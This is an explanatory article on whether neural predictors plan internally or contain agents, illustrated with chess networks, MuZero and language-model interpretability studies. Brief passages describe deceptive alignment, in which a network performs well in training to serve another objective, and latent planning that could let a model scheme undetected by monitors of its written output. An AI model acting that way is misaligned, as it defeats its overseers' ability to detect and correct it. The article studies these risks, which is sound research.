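# Implicit planning in predictive models, and whether a predictor can contain an agent

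## What do prediction, planning and agency mean in a neural network?

Implicit planning is planning that a neural network does in its internal computations, although its designers built in no planner. It matters most for predictors, which learn to assign probabilities to data, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a chess game, and are trained only to be accurate. Some data is hard to predict without working out what is likely to come later, so a predictor might learn to plan because planning improves its predictions.

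Some researchers argue that very accurate prediction requires goal-directed computation inside the network, and that this computation could use the network's outputs to pursue its own goals. Others reply that training on accuracy alone never favours an output for its effects, and that a network can compute plans and model people with goals without having a goal itself. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take the second view and try to rebut six arguments for the first, most of which involve a subroutine hijacking the system around it.

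### Next-token prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at position *t* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the network gives the true token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of 0.01. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over the training data.

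The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data, including the frequencies of mistakes. Suppose players of a certain strength, in a certain kind of position, blunder seven times in ten and find the best move the other three times. A predictor that gives the blunder 0.7 and the best move 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A predictor that gives the blunder 0.1 and the best move 0.9 has an average loss of 1.64, even though it favors the better move.

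We can tell from the loss what training selects for, but not what computation it produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction, although a person doing arithmetic thinks about numbers. It gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which predicts line breaks by rotating curves that represent character counts in a six-dimensional space. The comparison allows for planning inside a predictor, but whether a given predictor plans has to be tested by experiment.

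A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Most language models are transformers. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small one on the written records of 16 million chess games, one character at a time. The network turns each character into a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through 16 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier characters, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns that vector into a score (a logit) for each of the 32 characters in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input,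 while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

To write text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Karvonen's network plays chess this way, and 99.8% of its moves are legal, though nobody gave it the rules. During next-token training, the input always comes from the training data, so a bad guess never changes later input, whereas during generation every sampled token becomes part of the input for all later ones. Most language models in use have also been trained further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all leading language models as purely predictive models that were then trained this way.

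### World models, plans, agents and mesa-optimisers

A world model is an internal representation from which a system can compute the consequences of events or actions. Cohen and Hutter stress that a world model used for choosing actions must predict the consequences of every action under consideration, including those never taken. Karvonen uses the term for something weaker, a representation of the current board that the network builds from the moves so far. This representation tracks the consequences of moves already played. Planning also requires the network to compute what would follow from moves that haven't been played, and the board representation alone does not show that it does this.

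Planning means representing a future outcome and the steps that lead to it, and using that representation to choose a present output. A conventional chess engine plans explicitly, using a search procedure that an engineer can find in its code. Implicit planning happens without a separate procedure of this kind. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls it latent planning and contrasts it with written-out reasoning, whose intermediate steps a reader can inspect.

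Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning in language models. Take the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a good model continues with "an accountant". A representation of *accountant* must cause the model to produce that word later, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to produce earlier words that fit, here "an" rather than "a", which they call backward planning. The second condition excludes many cases. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent *Austin*, and that representation may later cause it to produce the word. But the next word, "is", is easy to predict without knowing the capital, so the representation probably plays no part in producing "is".

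An agent is a system that selects its outputs for their expected effect on some outcome. Agency is narrower than planning, since a system can use a plan for something other than deciding what to do.

The term mesa-optimiser comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it runs no search. The person who designed it was an optimiser, and so is gradient descent, which searches through settings of a network's weights. If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one used in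 training. In their example, a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may end up with the objective of reaching red things.

Two features of this definition are easy to miss. A mesa-optimiser is the whole network, considered as an algorithm, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a "subagent" that has emerged inside it. And the definition concerns internal structure. As Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP, behaviour in training can't separate a network that searches for an objective from a bundle of heuristics that gives the same answers, though the two may behave very differently in new situations. (The worst case he describes is deceptive alignment, in which a network performs well in training as a means to some other objective.)

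Search alone does not make a network an agent in the sense used here. A network could search possible lines of play in a chess game for the strongest one and use the result only to set a probability.

### One chess network and three claims about it

Maia-2 is a transformer that predicts the moves of human chess players. Its input is a position and the two players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It is trained to match the moves that players with those ratings make, including their mistakes.

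Someone might make three different claims about a network like this. The first is that it computes a plan. If a strong player is about to give up a queen to force mate, the sacrifice is hard to predict without following the line to its end, and the network might do this in its activations. The second is that the network represents a player who has a goal, such as one who is attacking the king and tends to overlook threats elsewhere. The third is that the network chooses its own outputs to bring something about. This would be true if it raised the probability of a move because a program would then play the move and some result would follow.

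A model can compute a plan without choosing its outputs for their effects. For example, a model that predicts a chess player's moves can compute a line that ends in checkmate and use it as evidence about what the player will do. It then gives each move the probability that the evidence supports, without comparing possible outputs by what they would cause.

Representing a player with a goal doesn't entail it either, and there is some evidence for this. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3, a successor that predicts the human's actual move 57.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose substantially when the input included the seven previous positions. The strength of a move hardly depends on how the position came about, so much of the gain probably comes from what the earlier positions reveal about the player, though some may come from facts such as castling rights,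 which the placement of the pieces doesn't show. The extra information helps the network predict someone who is trying to win, but this doesn't mean the network has that goal itself.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between predicting a player's move and selecting a move in order to win. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when given low player ratings and the best move when given high ones. For ratings below 1200, it ranked the best move first in only 14.4% of cases. They then froze the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer, which maps activations to moves. On positions not used in the retraining, the figure rose to 82.8%. A linear layer can only reweight what the activations already contain, so the information needed for the better move was present even when the original network predicted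 the blunder. Leaving that information unused helps a model predict weak players' moves, but would not help a system that selected its moves in order to win.

This result has limits. Each retrained layer specialized in one chess concept and mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. The concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, describe the current position, so the experiment provides little evidence about planning. It also rules out only the obvious goal.

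If we change what a prediction would lead to but keep the player's likely move the same, a pure predictor's output shouldn't change, but an agent's could, because an agent chooses outputs for their effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build their proposal on this contrast in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their ideal predictor models the plans and deceptions of others and forecasts the effects of its own answers, but its answers depend on its data and prior assumptions, not on any preference about those effects. They argue that training could produce this design under stated assumptions. That doesn't show what ordinary next-token training produces, and a network that computes plans and models players could logically also be an agent.

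When a program plays the predicted moves on a real board, the predictor acts as an imitation learner. Its games look purposeful because the human games it learned from were purposeful.

### Reading and changing activations

Behaviour leaves these questions open, so researchers look at activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read some property from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Karvonen trained probes to classify each square of the board as empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece. The best were right 99.6% of the time on new games. Probes on a network with random weights reached about 75%, so the relevant measure is the improvement over that figure. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network, although the trained network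 had never received a rating.

But a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe read. The researcher trains the probe to find any trace of the property, which may play no part in producing the output. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6... A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Jiao and colleagues could read 172 chess concepts from Maia-2's activations with about 96% accuracy, and the accuracy barely changed with the rating. Yet in the positions they had selected, at ratings too low for the model to predict the best move, 93.7% of the predicted moves failed to deal with the concept at issue.

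To find out what the network uses, researchers change its activations and watch the output. An ablation removes part of the computation. For example, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) subtracts the contribution of one attention head, a component of the attention step, and measures how much a move's score changes. A patch replaces activations with others, often ones recorded on a different input. If we copy activations from one chess position into the forward pass for another, and the prediction changes to suit the first position, those activations contain the information that made the predictions differ. The choice of replacement can change the conclusion researchers draw from the same network and data. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, used six types of intervention for that reason.

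Steering adds a direction to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where *x* is the residual stream, *d* a direction associated with some property and α the strength of the push. Karvonen used this to delete a piece from the network's internal board. He subtracted the direction that a probe had found for, say, a pawn on c2, and left the written record of the game untouched. Without the intervention, only 40.5% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, typically because the network went on moving it. With the intervention, 92.0% were. So the network does use its representation of the board to choose moves, which the probe alone could not establish. The edit was not a clean one, since it also blurred the positions of other pawns.

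Karvonen did the same with skill. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation he suggests for the low initial rate is that the network infers from a chaotic opening that the players are weak, and therefore predicts weak moves.

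Steering can also test for planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) subtracts a direction tied to a word the model has not yet written, then has the model continue from that point. If the word disappears and the words leading up to it also change, the representation was influencing both.

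## How does planning with an explicit model differ from planning inside the weights?

A tree search and a plain neural network can choose the same action for quite different reasons. The difference appears when the problem changes, and a four-state problem is enough to show it.

### A worked example

Suppose a system starts at A and can go to B or to C. B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. C gives nothing but leads to D, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a factor called the discount (γ). The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best state that can come next:

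$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s')$$

Here *s′* ranges over the states one step away, and the second term is zero if the episode has ended. We work backward from the end, which is called backing up values. D is worth 10 and B is worth 1. C is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. From A, going to B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going to C is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so C is the better choice.

A planner has the map and the rewards, and uses them to calculate where to go when it reaches A. A stored rule, "at A, go to C", leads to the same action without a map or calculation. Training could produce such a rule because going to C had earned high rewards before.

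A layered network could also take the map and the rewards as its input and spread value backward, with each layer applying the formula once to every state. If all values start at zero, they develop like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| After layer 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| After layer 3 | 8.1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

To choose at A, the network compares its values for B and C. With one layer, it would pick B because the reward at D hasn't yet affected the value of C, but with two or more it would pick C.

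If D's reward is then set to 0, the planner recalculates C's value as 0 and goes to B. The layered network also switches to B, because its input includes the new reward, which C's value depends on. The stored rule still leads to C and gets no reward until further training changes it.

The planner switches only if its model includes the change. If its map still lists a reward of 10 at D, it goes to C, as the stored rule does. A better stored rule can also pass this test. "Go to C if D's reward is above 1.11, otherwise go to B" gives the right answer for any reward at D without computing a value for C. The rule fails if the path from C to D closes, or if B's reward rises to 20. With four states, someone could write a rule for every case. A maze with 100 squares, each open or blocked, has about 10³⁰ layouts, so a network that handles new mazes reliably must be computing something more general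 than a separate rule for each layout.

### From built-in search to learned planning

Real systems differ in how much of this calculation their designers supply. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), the designers supplied both the model, which is the rules of the game, and the planner, which is Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) combines this search with a neural network that gives, for any position, a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that have a high probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits. The rules determine where each move leads. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search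 updates the averages along the path. After hundreds of simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.

MuZero keeps the tree search but learns the model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

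The representation function *h* turns past observations *o*, such as recent board positions, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action *a*, and predicts the immediate reward *r* and the next hidden state. The prediction function *f* gives move probabilities **p** and a value *v* for a hidden state. The search can explore imagined futures by applying *g* repeatedly. The program checks the legality of moves only at the real position. Deeper in the search tree, it relies on the network having learned to avoid giving weight to moves that never occur in play.

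To train these functions, Schrittwieser and colleagues encoded the start of a stretch of recorded play and ran *g* for five steps with the actions actually taken. They trained the predictions to match the observed rewards, the move probabilities that the search had produced, and the later outcome or return. Nothing in the training required the hidden state to resemble the board. In the example above, the hidden state for C could omit everything about C except that a reward of 10 lies one step ahead. With this model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

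An engineer can find MuZero's search in the code but cannot easily read the states it searches through. The learned model is also less general than a set of rules. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predictions with the true results in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The more a way of acting differed from the one that generated the training data, the less accurately the model predicted its value. If training play had almost always gone from A to C, for example, the prediction for B might be far off, and a longer search would not correct it. MuZero partly avoids this because the move probabilities steer the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

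*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) builds the planning calculation into a network's layers, much like the layered network in the example, so there is no separate search procedure. On a grid, a convolution scores every possible move from each square by combining the square's reward and value with those of its neighbours, and the highest score becomes the square's new value. The network repeats these two operations *K* times with the same weights, where *K* grows with the size of the grid. The designers fix this structure, and training determines which parts of the map image count as rewarding and how moves change the position.

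Tamar and colleagues trained the network to imitate shortest paths, then tested it on maps with new obstacles. On 28-by-28 grids it reached the goal in 97% of cases, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary convolutional network. Yet their error rates in predicting the next step of the shortest path were close, at 11% and 13%. The ordinary network had learned the easy parts of each route but failed at the steps that determined whether it reached the goal. A predictor that plans can therefore have nearly the same average accuracy as one that doesn't.

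In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), training produces the planner too. A reinforcement learning agent gets access to a world model and learns how to use it. Before each real action, the agent typically takes 19 imaginary steps. At each step, it chooses an action to try in the model and decides whether to return to the real starting point. It receives the predicted rewards and values, along with the average and best returns of the options tried so far. Only real rewards train its choices, so it could learn to search thoroughly or to ignore the model. The agent was tested on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. It solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model.

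The Thinker agent uses its world model as an external tool, although Chung and colleagues train both the agent and the model. They also made planning easier to learn by giving the agent summaries that resemble the statistics used in tree search. Unlike MuZero's model, which predicts hidden states, Thinker's model predicts images, so a person can watch the plans the agent tries out.

The designers of a plain network, at the far end, supply neither the model nor the planner. If the network plans, training has produced both, and both are somewhere in the same weights. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) reports that recurrent networks of this kind, which carry activations from one step to the next, behaved like planners in several respects. On a navigation task, a value iteration network solved 80% of cases after a million steps of experience, compared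 with 30% for the plain network. After ten million steps, the value iteration network solved 97% and the plain network 99%. The built-in calculation sped up learning on this task but wasn't necessary for a good final result.

| System | World model | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Supplied: the rules | Supplied: tree search |
| MuZero | Learned | Supplied: tree search |
| Value iteration network | Learned within a fixed structure | Supplied: repeated layers |
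| Thinker | Learned separately, then offered to the agent | Learned |
| Plain network | Learned, if present | Learned, if present |

Only the plain network can plan implicitly in the sense used here. Some researchers, including Guez and colleagues, also use "implicit" for planning by networks with a planning structure built into their layers.

### Telling a plan from a stored response

Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to copy a planner until the two almost always make the same choices. They prefer to judge by behaviour, and say a planner should cope with a huge variety of situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think. By the definition used here, though, such behaviour is only evidence of planning.

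The change to D's reward suggests one test. We alter the goal, or what the actions lead to, and see whether the choice changes correctly. The change must be visible to the network, or even a perfect planner would fail. Training must also not have covered it, or a stored rule with enough conditions would pass. Tamar and colleagues' new maps meet both requirements. A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, because a network might plan correctly with a poor model of the altered problem.

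Another test is whether more computation changes the system's answer. A stored rule gives the same answer however long it runs, but the layered network switches from B to C when it gets a second layer. AlphaZero plays better with more time per move. MuZero was trained at Go with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet it still benefited from searches of ten seconds. It also did as well with its learned model as a search that used the true rules. On Atari games, its improvement was small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, so a system can plan and still gain little from planning longer.

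Researchers can give a recurrent network extra computation by making the agent stand still for a few steps before it acts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a Sokoban network solves more levels this way. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit is larger on levels with longer solutions. The second finding is more informative, because the first could mean only that the extra steps let the network finish processing the picture. A standard transformer runs the same number of layers for each token, so this test has no direct equivalent within a single forward pass.

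The most direct test is to change the supposed plan. In the layered network, after layer 1 computes a value of 10 for D, we could overwrite it with 0 and leave the input alone. Layer 2 would then give C a value of 0, and the network would choose B. If the network still chose C, it would not be using that value.

We should also check how the edit affects the values that lead to the choice. Overwriting D's value should lower C's value and leave B's unchanged. If the choice changes but C's value does not, the network may have linked D directly to the action, without representing the step between them. Hanna and Ameisen's backward-planning condition serves the same purpose for text.

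### Can we read an agent's plan?

If a plan determines what an agent will do, someone who can read the plan should be able to predict the agent's actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested how well this works for three kinds of agents. Explicitly planning agents, such as MuZero and Thinker, plan with a world model or simulator. Implicitly planning agents, such as Guez and colleagues' recurrent network, have no such model or planning algorithm but behave as if they plan. Non-planning agents also lack a model and planning algorithm, and they don't behave as if they plan. The example was a non-recurrent network trained with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning method.

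One study trained four agents on Sokoban: two that plan with an explicit model (MuZero and Thinker), a recurrent network, and an agent that does not plan. It then trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current state and action, the predictor for MuZero was right 40% of the time. When it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero's search had visited most, it was right 87% of the time. Adding Thinker's plans to its predictor's input improved accuracy by a similar amount. For the recurrent network and the non-planning agent, adding the agent's activations improved accuracy only moderately.

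This doesn't show that the recurrent network plans less than MuZero. The predictor received MuZero's plan as a ready-made sequence of states, actions and rewards, but had to work out what the recurrent network's activations meant. Activations also helped the predictor with the agent that supposedly doesn't plan. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain a plan, or may just describe the current state in a form that is easier to learn from, and their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. They sorted the agents into the three kinds by design and previously reported behaviour, without testing for a plan inside. The experiment therefore measures how easily an outside predictor can use the information inside each agent.

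For agents without a readable plan, the researchers ran the agent in a learned simulation of the puzzle and watched what it did. With an accurate simulation, this predicted the agent's actions even better than explicit plans had for other agents. But when the researchers made the world models worse, for example by shrinking them or adding random failures to the agent's moves, these predictions generally lost more accuracy than those based on explicit plans. An agent in a faulty simulation can meet states unlike any it saw in training and then behave differently than it would in the real puzzle. An explicit plan, even a flawed one, is still the plan the agent is using. These results come from one game and four learning algorithms.

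### What happens when search is compressed into layers

Planning after a problem arrives is decision-time computation. Amortised computation happens earlier, during training, which stores useful results in the weights so that later decisions can reuse them. AlphaZero and MuZero use both. The search improves on the network's first guess, and training moves the network's future guesses toward what the search found. Good guesses also make the search more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for the engine Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

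Amortising planning into the weights makes choosing a move faster. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games, while its network alone needs to evaluate only the current position. After training, MuZero played Atari games well even when it chose moves from the network's probabilities with no real search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) similarly found that, in most of the environments tested, search helped mainly by producing better training targets and more informative experience. Search at evaluation time made a large difference in only two, the control task Acrobot and Go on a 9-by-9 board. He and colleagues, however, found that MuZero did substantially better with search than with the network's probabilities alone in all three of their environments. They note that some of this advantage may come from the value estimates at the ends of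 the search paths rather than from the learned model.

Chess also shows how far search can be compressed into a network's weights. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on Stockfish's evaluations. The network reached a grandmaster-level online rating without any search, though it did not reproduce Stockfish perfectly.

When planning happens inside the weights, we lose the ability to adapt the computation to the problem. A search can run longer on a difficult position, while a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation on every problem. The search's operator can also give it a new goal or a corrected model without retraining. In the example, the two states C and D needed two layers. If the reward were at the end of a chain of ten states, the same scheme would need ten layers, although a network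 might learn a shortcut that needs fewer. For familiar problems, the network can also store the answer and skip the chain, but that answer may be wrong when the problem changes.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a chain language models can learn to follow within one forward pass. The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node. The model receives the list of connections and the node at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to follow the connections along a branch. Training rewarded only the final answer and used branches of a single length for each model.

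Xu and colleagues found that a small eight-layer transformer learned to handle up to three planning steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. The standard was lenient, because they counted any accuracy detectably better than chance as success.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is discovering the procedure when only a complete solution earns any credit. The number of layers does not seem to have limited them. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't raise its limit. Large models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, yet the same kind of model trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. On problems that were too long for them, the fine-tuned models usually named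 a node on the correct branch but not the first one, as if they had traced the path backward and stopped partway.

They also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps in one forward pass after training on a mixture of short and long problems. This affects how far the result applies to ordinary language models. Internet text contains both easy and hard problems, so pretraining may resemble that mixture more than it resembles training on problems of a single length.

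### Written reasoning

A model that writes out a chain of thought can get past the limit on what one forward pass computes, because it writes intermediate results as tokens and each later pass can start from them. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path from the target back to the centre. After only 20 training updates, the models solved problems with 20 steps, the longest tested.

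Planning in writing is decision-time computation, since the model does the work after it sees the problem and can write more for a harder one. Hanna and Ameisen describe it as explicit, verbalised planning. It is explicit in that people can read it, but unlike AlphaZero's search, it uses no separate planner or model supplied by the designers. The same network proposes a step, predicts what would follow and decides whether to continue.

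*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) distinguishes thinking as computation inside a policy (the rule or network that selects actions) from thinking as an action that the policy selects. The Sokoban networks think in the first way, and a model that writes its reasoning thinks in the second. Thinker's agent also chooses its imaginary steps, but it gets its predictions from a separate world model. If thoughts are actions, reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to stop thinking, which most decision-time planning methods have no natural way to decide.

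How much a model can plan without writing the plan down matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output. If the limits that Xu and colleagues found also hold for other kinds of reasoning, a model would have to write out its more complicated plans, where a monitor could read them. But the written plan might not be the one that determines the answer. We can check this as we do with activations, by changing a step in the text and seeing whether the later steps and the answer change with it.

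## Why would training to predict produce planning at all?

The loss in next-token training depends only on the probabilities a network assigns, so the network will learn to plan only if planning makes those probabilities more accurate and gradient descent can find a way to do it. The arguments that planning would help are fairly strong, but it is less certain that training will find a way to plan, and on some simple problems it doesn't.

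### Data made by planners

Much of the data that predictors learn from comes from people or programs with a goal. A chess player picks a move because of what it leads to, and a mathematician writes the early lines of a proof with the theorem in mind. A network that infers the goal and the steps toward it should predict the next step better.

In one chess position, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, with a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen on c4, and the diagonal from c4 to g8 is clear, so White can move the queen to g8, next to the king. The king can't take the queen because the knight guards that square, so the rook must. The rook now blocks the king's only way out, and the knight moves to f7, giving checkmate.

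Players rarely put a queen where a rook can take it, so a model that relies on surface statistics might give this move a probability of 5%. A model that finds the mate might give it 95%. If White plays the move, the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats for the model that relies on statistics and −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats for the model that finds the mate. (A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.)

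How much finding the mate improves the prediction depends on the player. If only one player in twenty at that level would see it, then 5% was already the right probability. So a good predictor needs to find the line and also estimate how likely this player is to find it.

How often such positions come up also matters. If they make up one move in a thousand, finding the mate lowers the average loss by only about 0.003 nats per move. Learning which moves are legal and which openings are popular probably lowers it far more, so we should expect a network to learn those things earlier. This particular mate, the smothered mate, is also well known. A network that has seen many examples could store the pattern and reach 95%, with the same loss, without following the moves. The argument therefore favours planning mainly where the positions are too varied for a network to store the answers.

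### Tokens that depend on later tokens

Sometimes the right next token depends on one that comes after it. Suppose 80% of writers would continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" and 20% with "a bookkeeper". The right probability for "an" is then 0.8. A model can compute this by adding up the probabilities of the nouns that begin with a vowel sound, which means considering the noun before predicting the article.

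The same holds for any text. The probability of the next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{t+2},\dots,x_n} P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots, x_n \mid x_{\le t})$$

No network could list all these continuations, but an accurate next-token probability has to agree with the sum over them. Conversely, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, the chain rule of probability lets us build any distribution over whole texts from next-token probabilities, including the distribution of texts by careful planners. Predicting one token at a time therefore doesn't limit what a sufficiently expressive model could represent. Bachmann and Nagarajan's objection is about what a model will learn in training.

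A model can also skip the sum and always predict the more common article, "a", as the smallest models that Hanna and Ameisen tested did.

### How a later loss trains an earlier computation

During training, a transformer predicts the next token at every position of a text, and the total loss is the sum of the losses on these predictions. Attention lets later positions use activations computed at earlier ones, so the network can learn to compute information at one position that helps predict later tokens as well as the next one. Suppose a story mentions a key under a doormat, and fifty words later a character bends down to pick something up. When the network predicts what the character picks up, an attention step can read the activations computed at the word "key". If the prediction is poor, the gradient runs back through the attention step and adjusts the weights so that activations at words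 like "key" carry more useful information next time.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by treating each position as if it had its own copy of the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} L_j$$

Here θᵢ is the copy at position *i*, and Lⱼ is the loss on the network's prediction from position *j*. With three positions, the sum has six terms. The three terms where *i* equals *j* train each position to make its own prediction. The other three, where *j* is larger than *i*, train a position to compute things that later predictions can use.

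A loss at a later position can change what the network computes and stores at an earlier one, because later positions read activations from the layers below the output. But the gradient doesn't pass through the earlier prediction itself, since the next input token comes from the training text whatever the model predicted. The later loss therefore can't favour a prediction because of the text that prediction would lead to.

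### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can often decode information about future tokens from a model's current activations. Wu and colleagues give two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes features at one position that are irrelevant to the current prediction but useful for a later one. This uses some of the network's capacity, so it may make the current prediction worse. Breadcrumbs are features that the network computes because they help the current prediction, and that turn out to help later ones too.

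To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used what they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but the researchers block the gradient from later losses to those activations. Training therefore doesn't reward computation at one position for helping predictions at later ones. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

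"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" begins with an artificial task that seems to require computing ahead. At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number and a switch. If the switch is off, it must repeat the number. If the switch is on, it must add up sin(10*x*) for each of the ten previous numbers *x*. A two-layer transformer does this best by computing each sine in the first layer when the number arrives, then adding the stored sines in the second layer when the switch is on. Without stored sines, it would have to compute all ten at once.

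The model trained in the ordinary way learned the efficient method. With the switch on 30% of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. With the switch on only 1% of the time, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary model still stored the sines, and its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

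English text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each:

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the past activations of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Without information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 nats, or 94%, of that reduction. Most of what a model of this size gains from earlier positions therefore seems to be breadcrumbs. The third row shows how much immediate accuracy the ordinary model gives up to prepare for later tokens. The model in that row reads the same stored activations but can devote each forward pass to the immediate prediction, and it does only 0.02 nats better.

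Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters up. Because these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, the myopic versions may have kept some of the pre-caching they learned there, which would make the true gap larger. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer distances.

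*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much bigger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with losses of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so the myopic models had learned simple syntax and were missing something else.

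### Why pre-caching is not the same as planning

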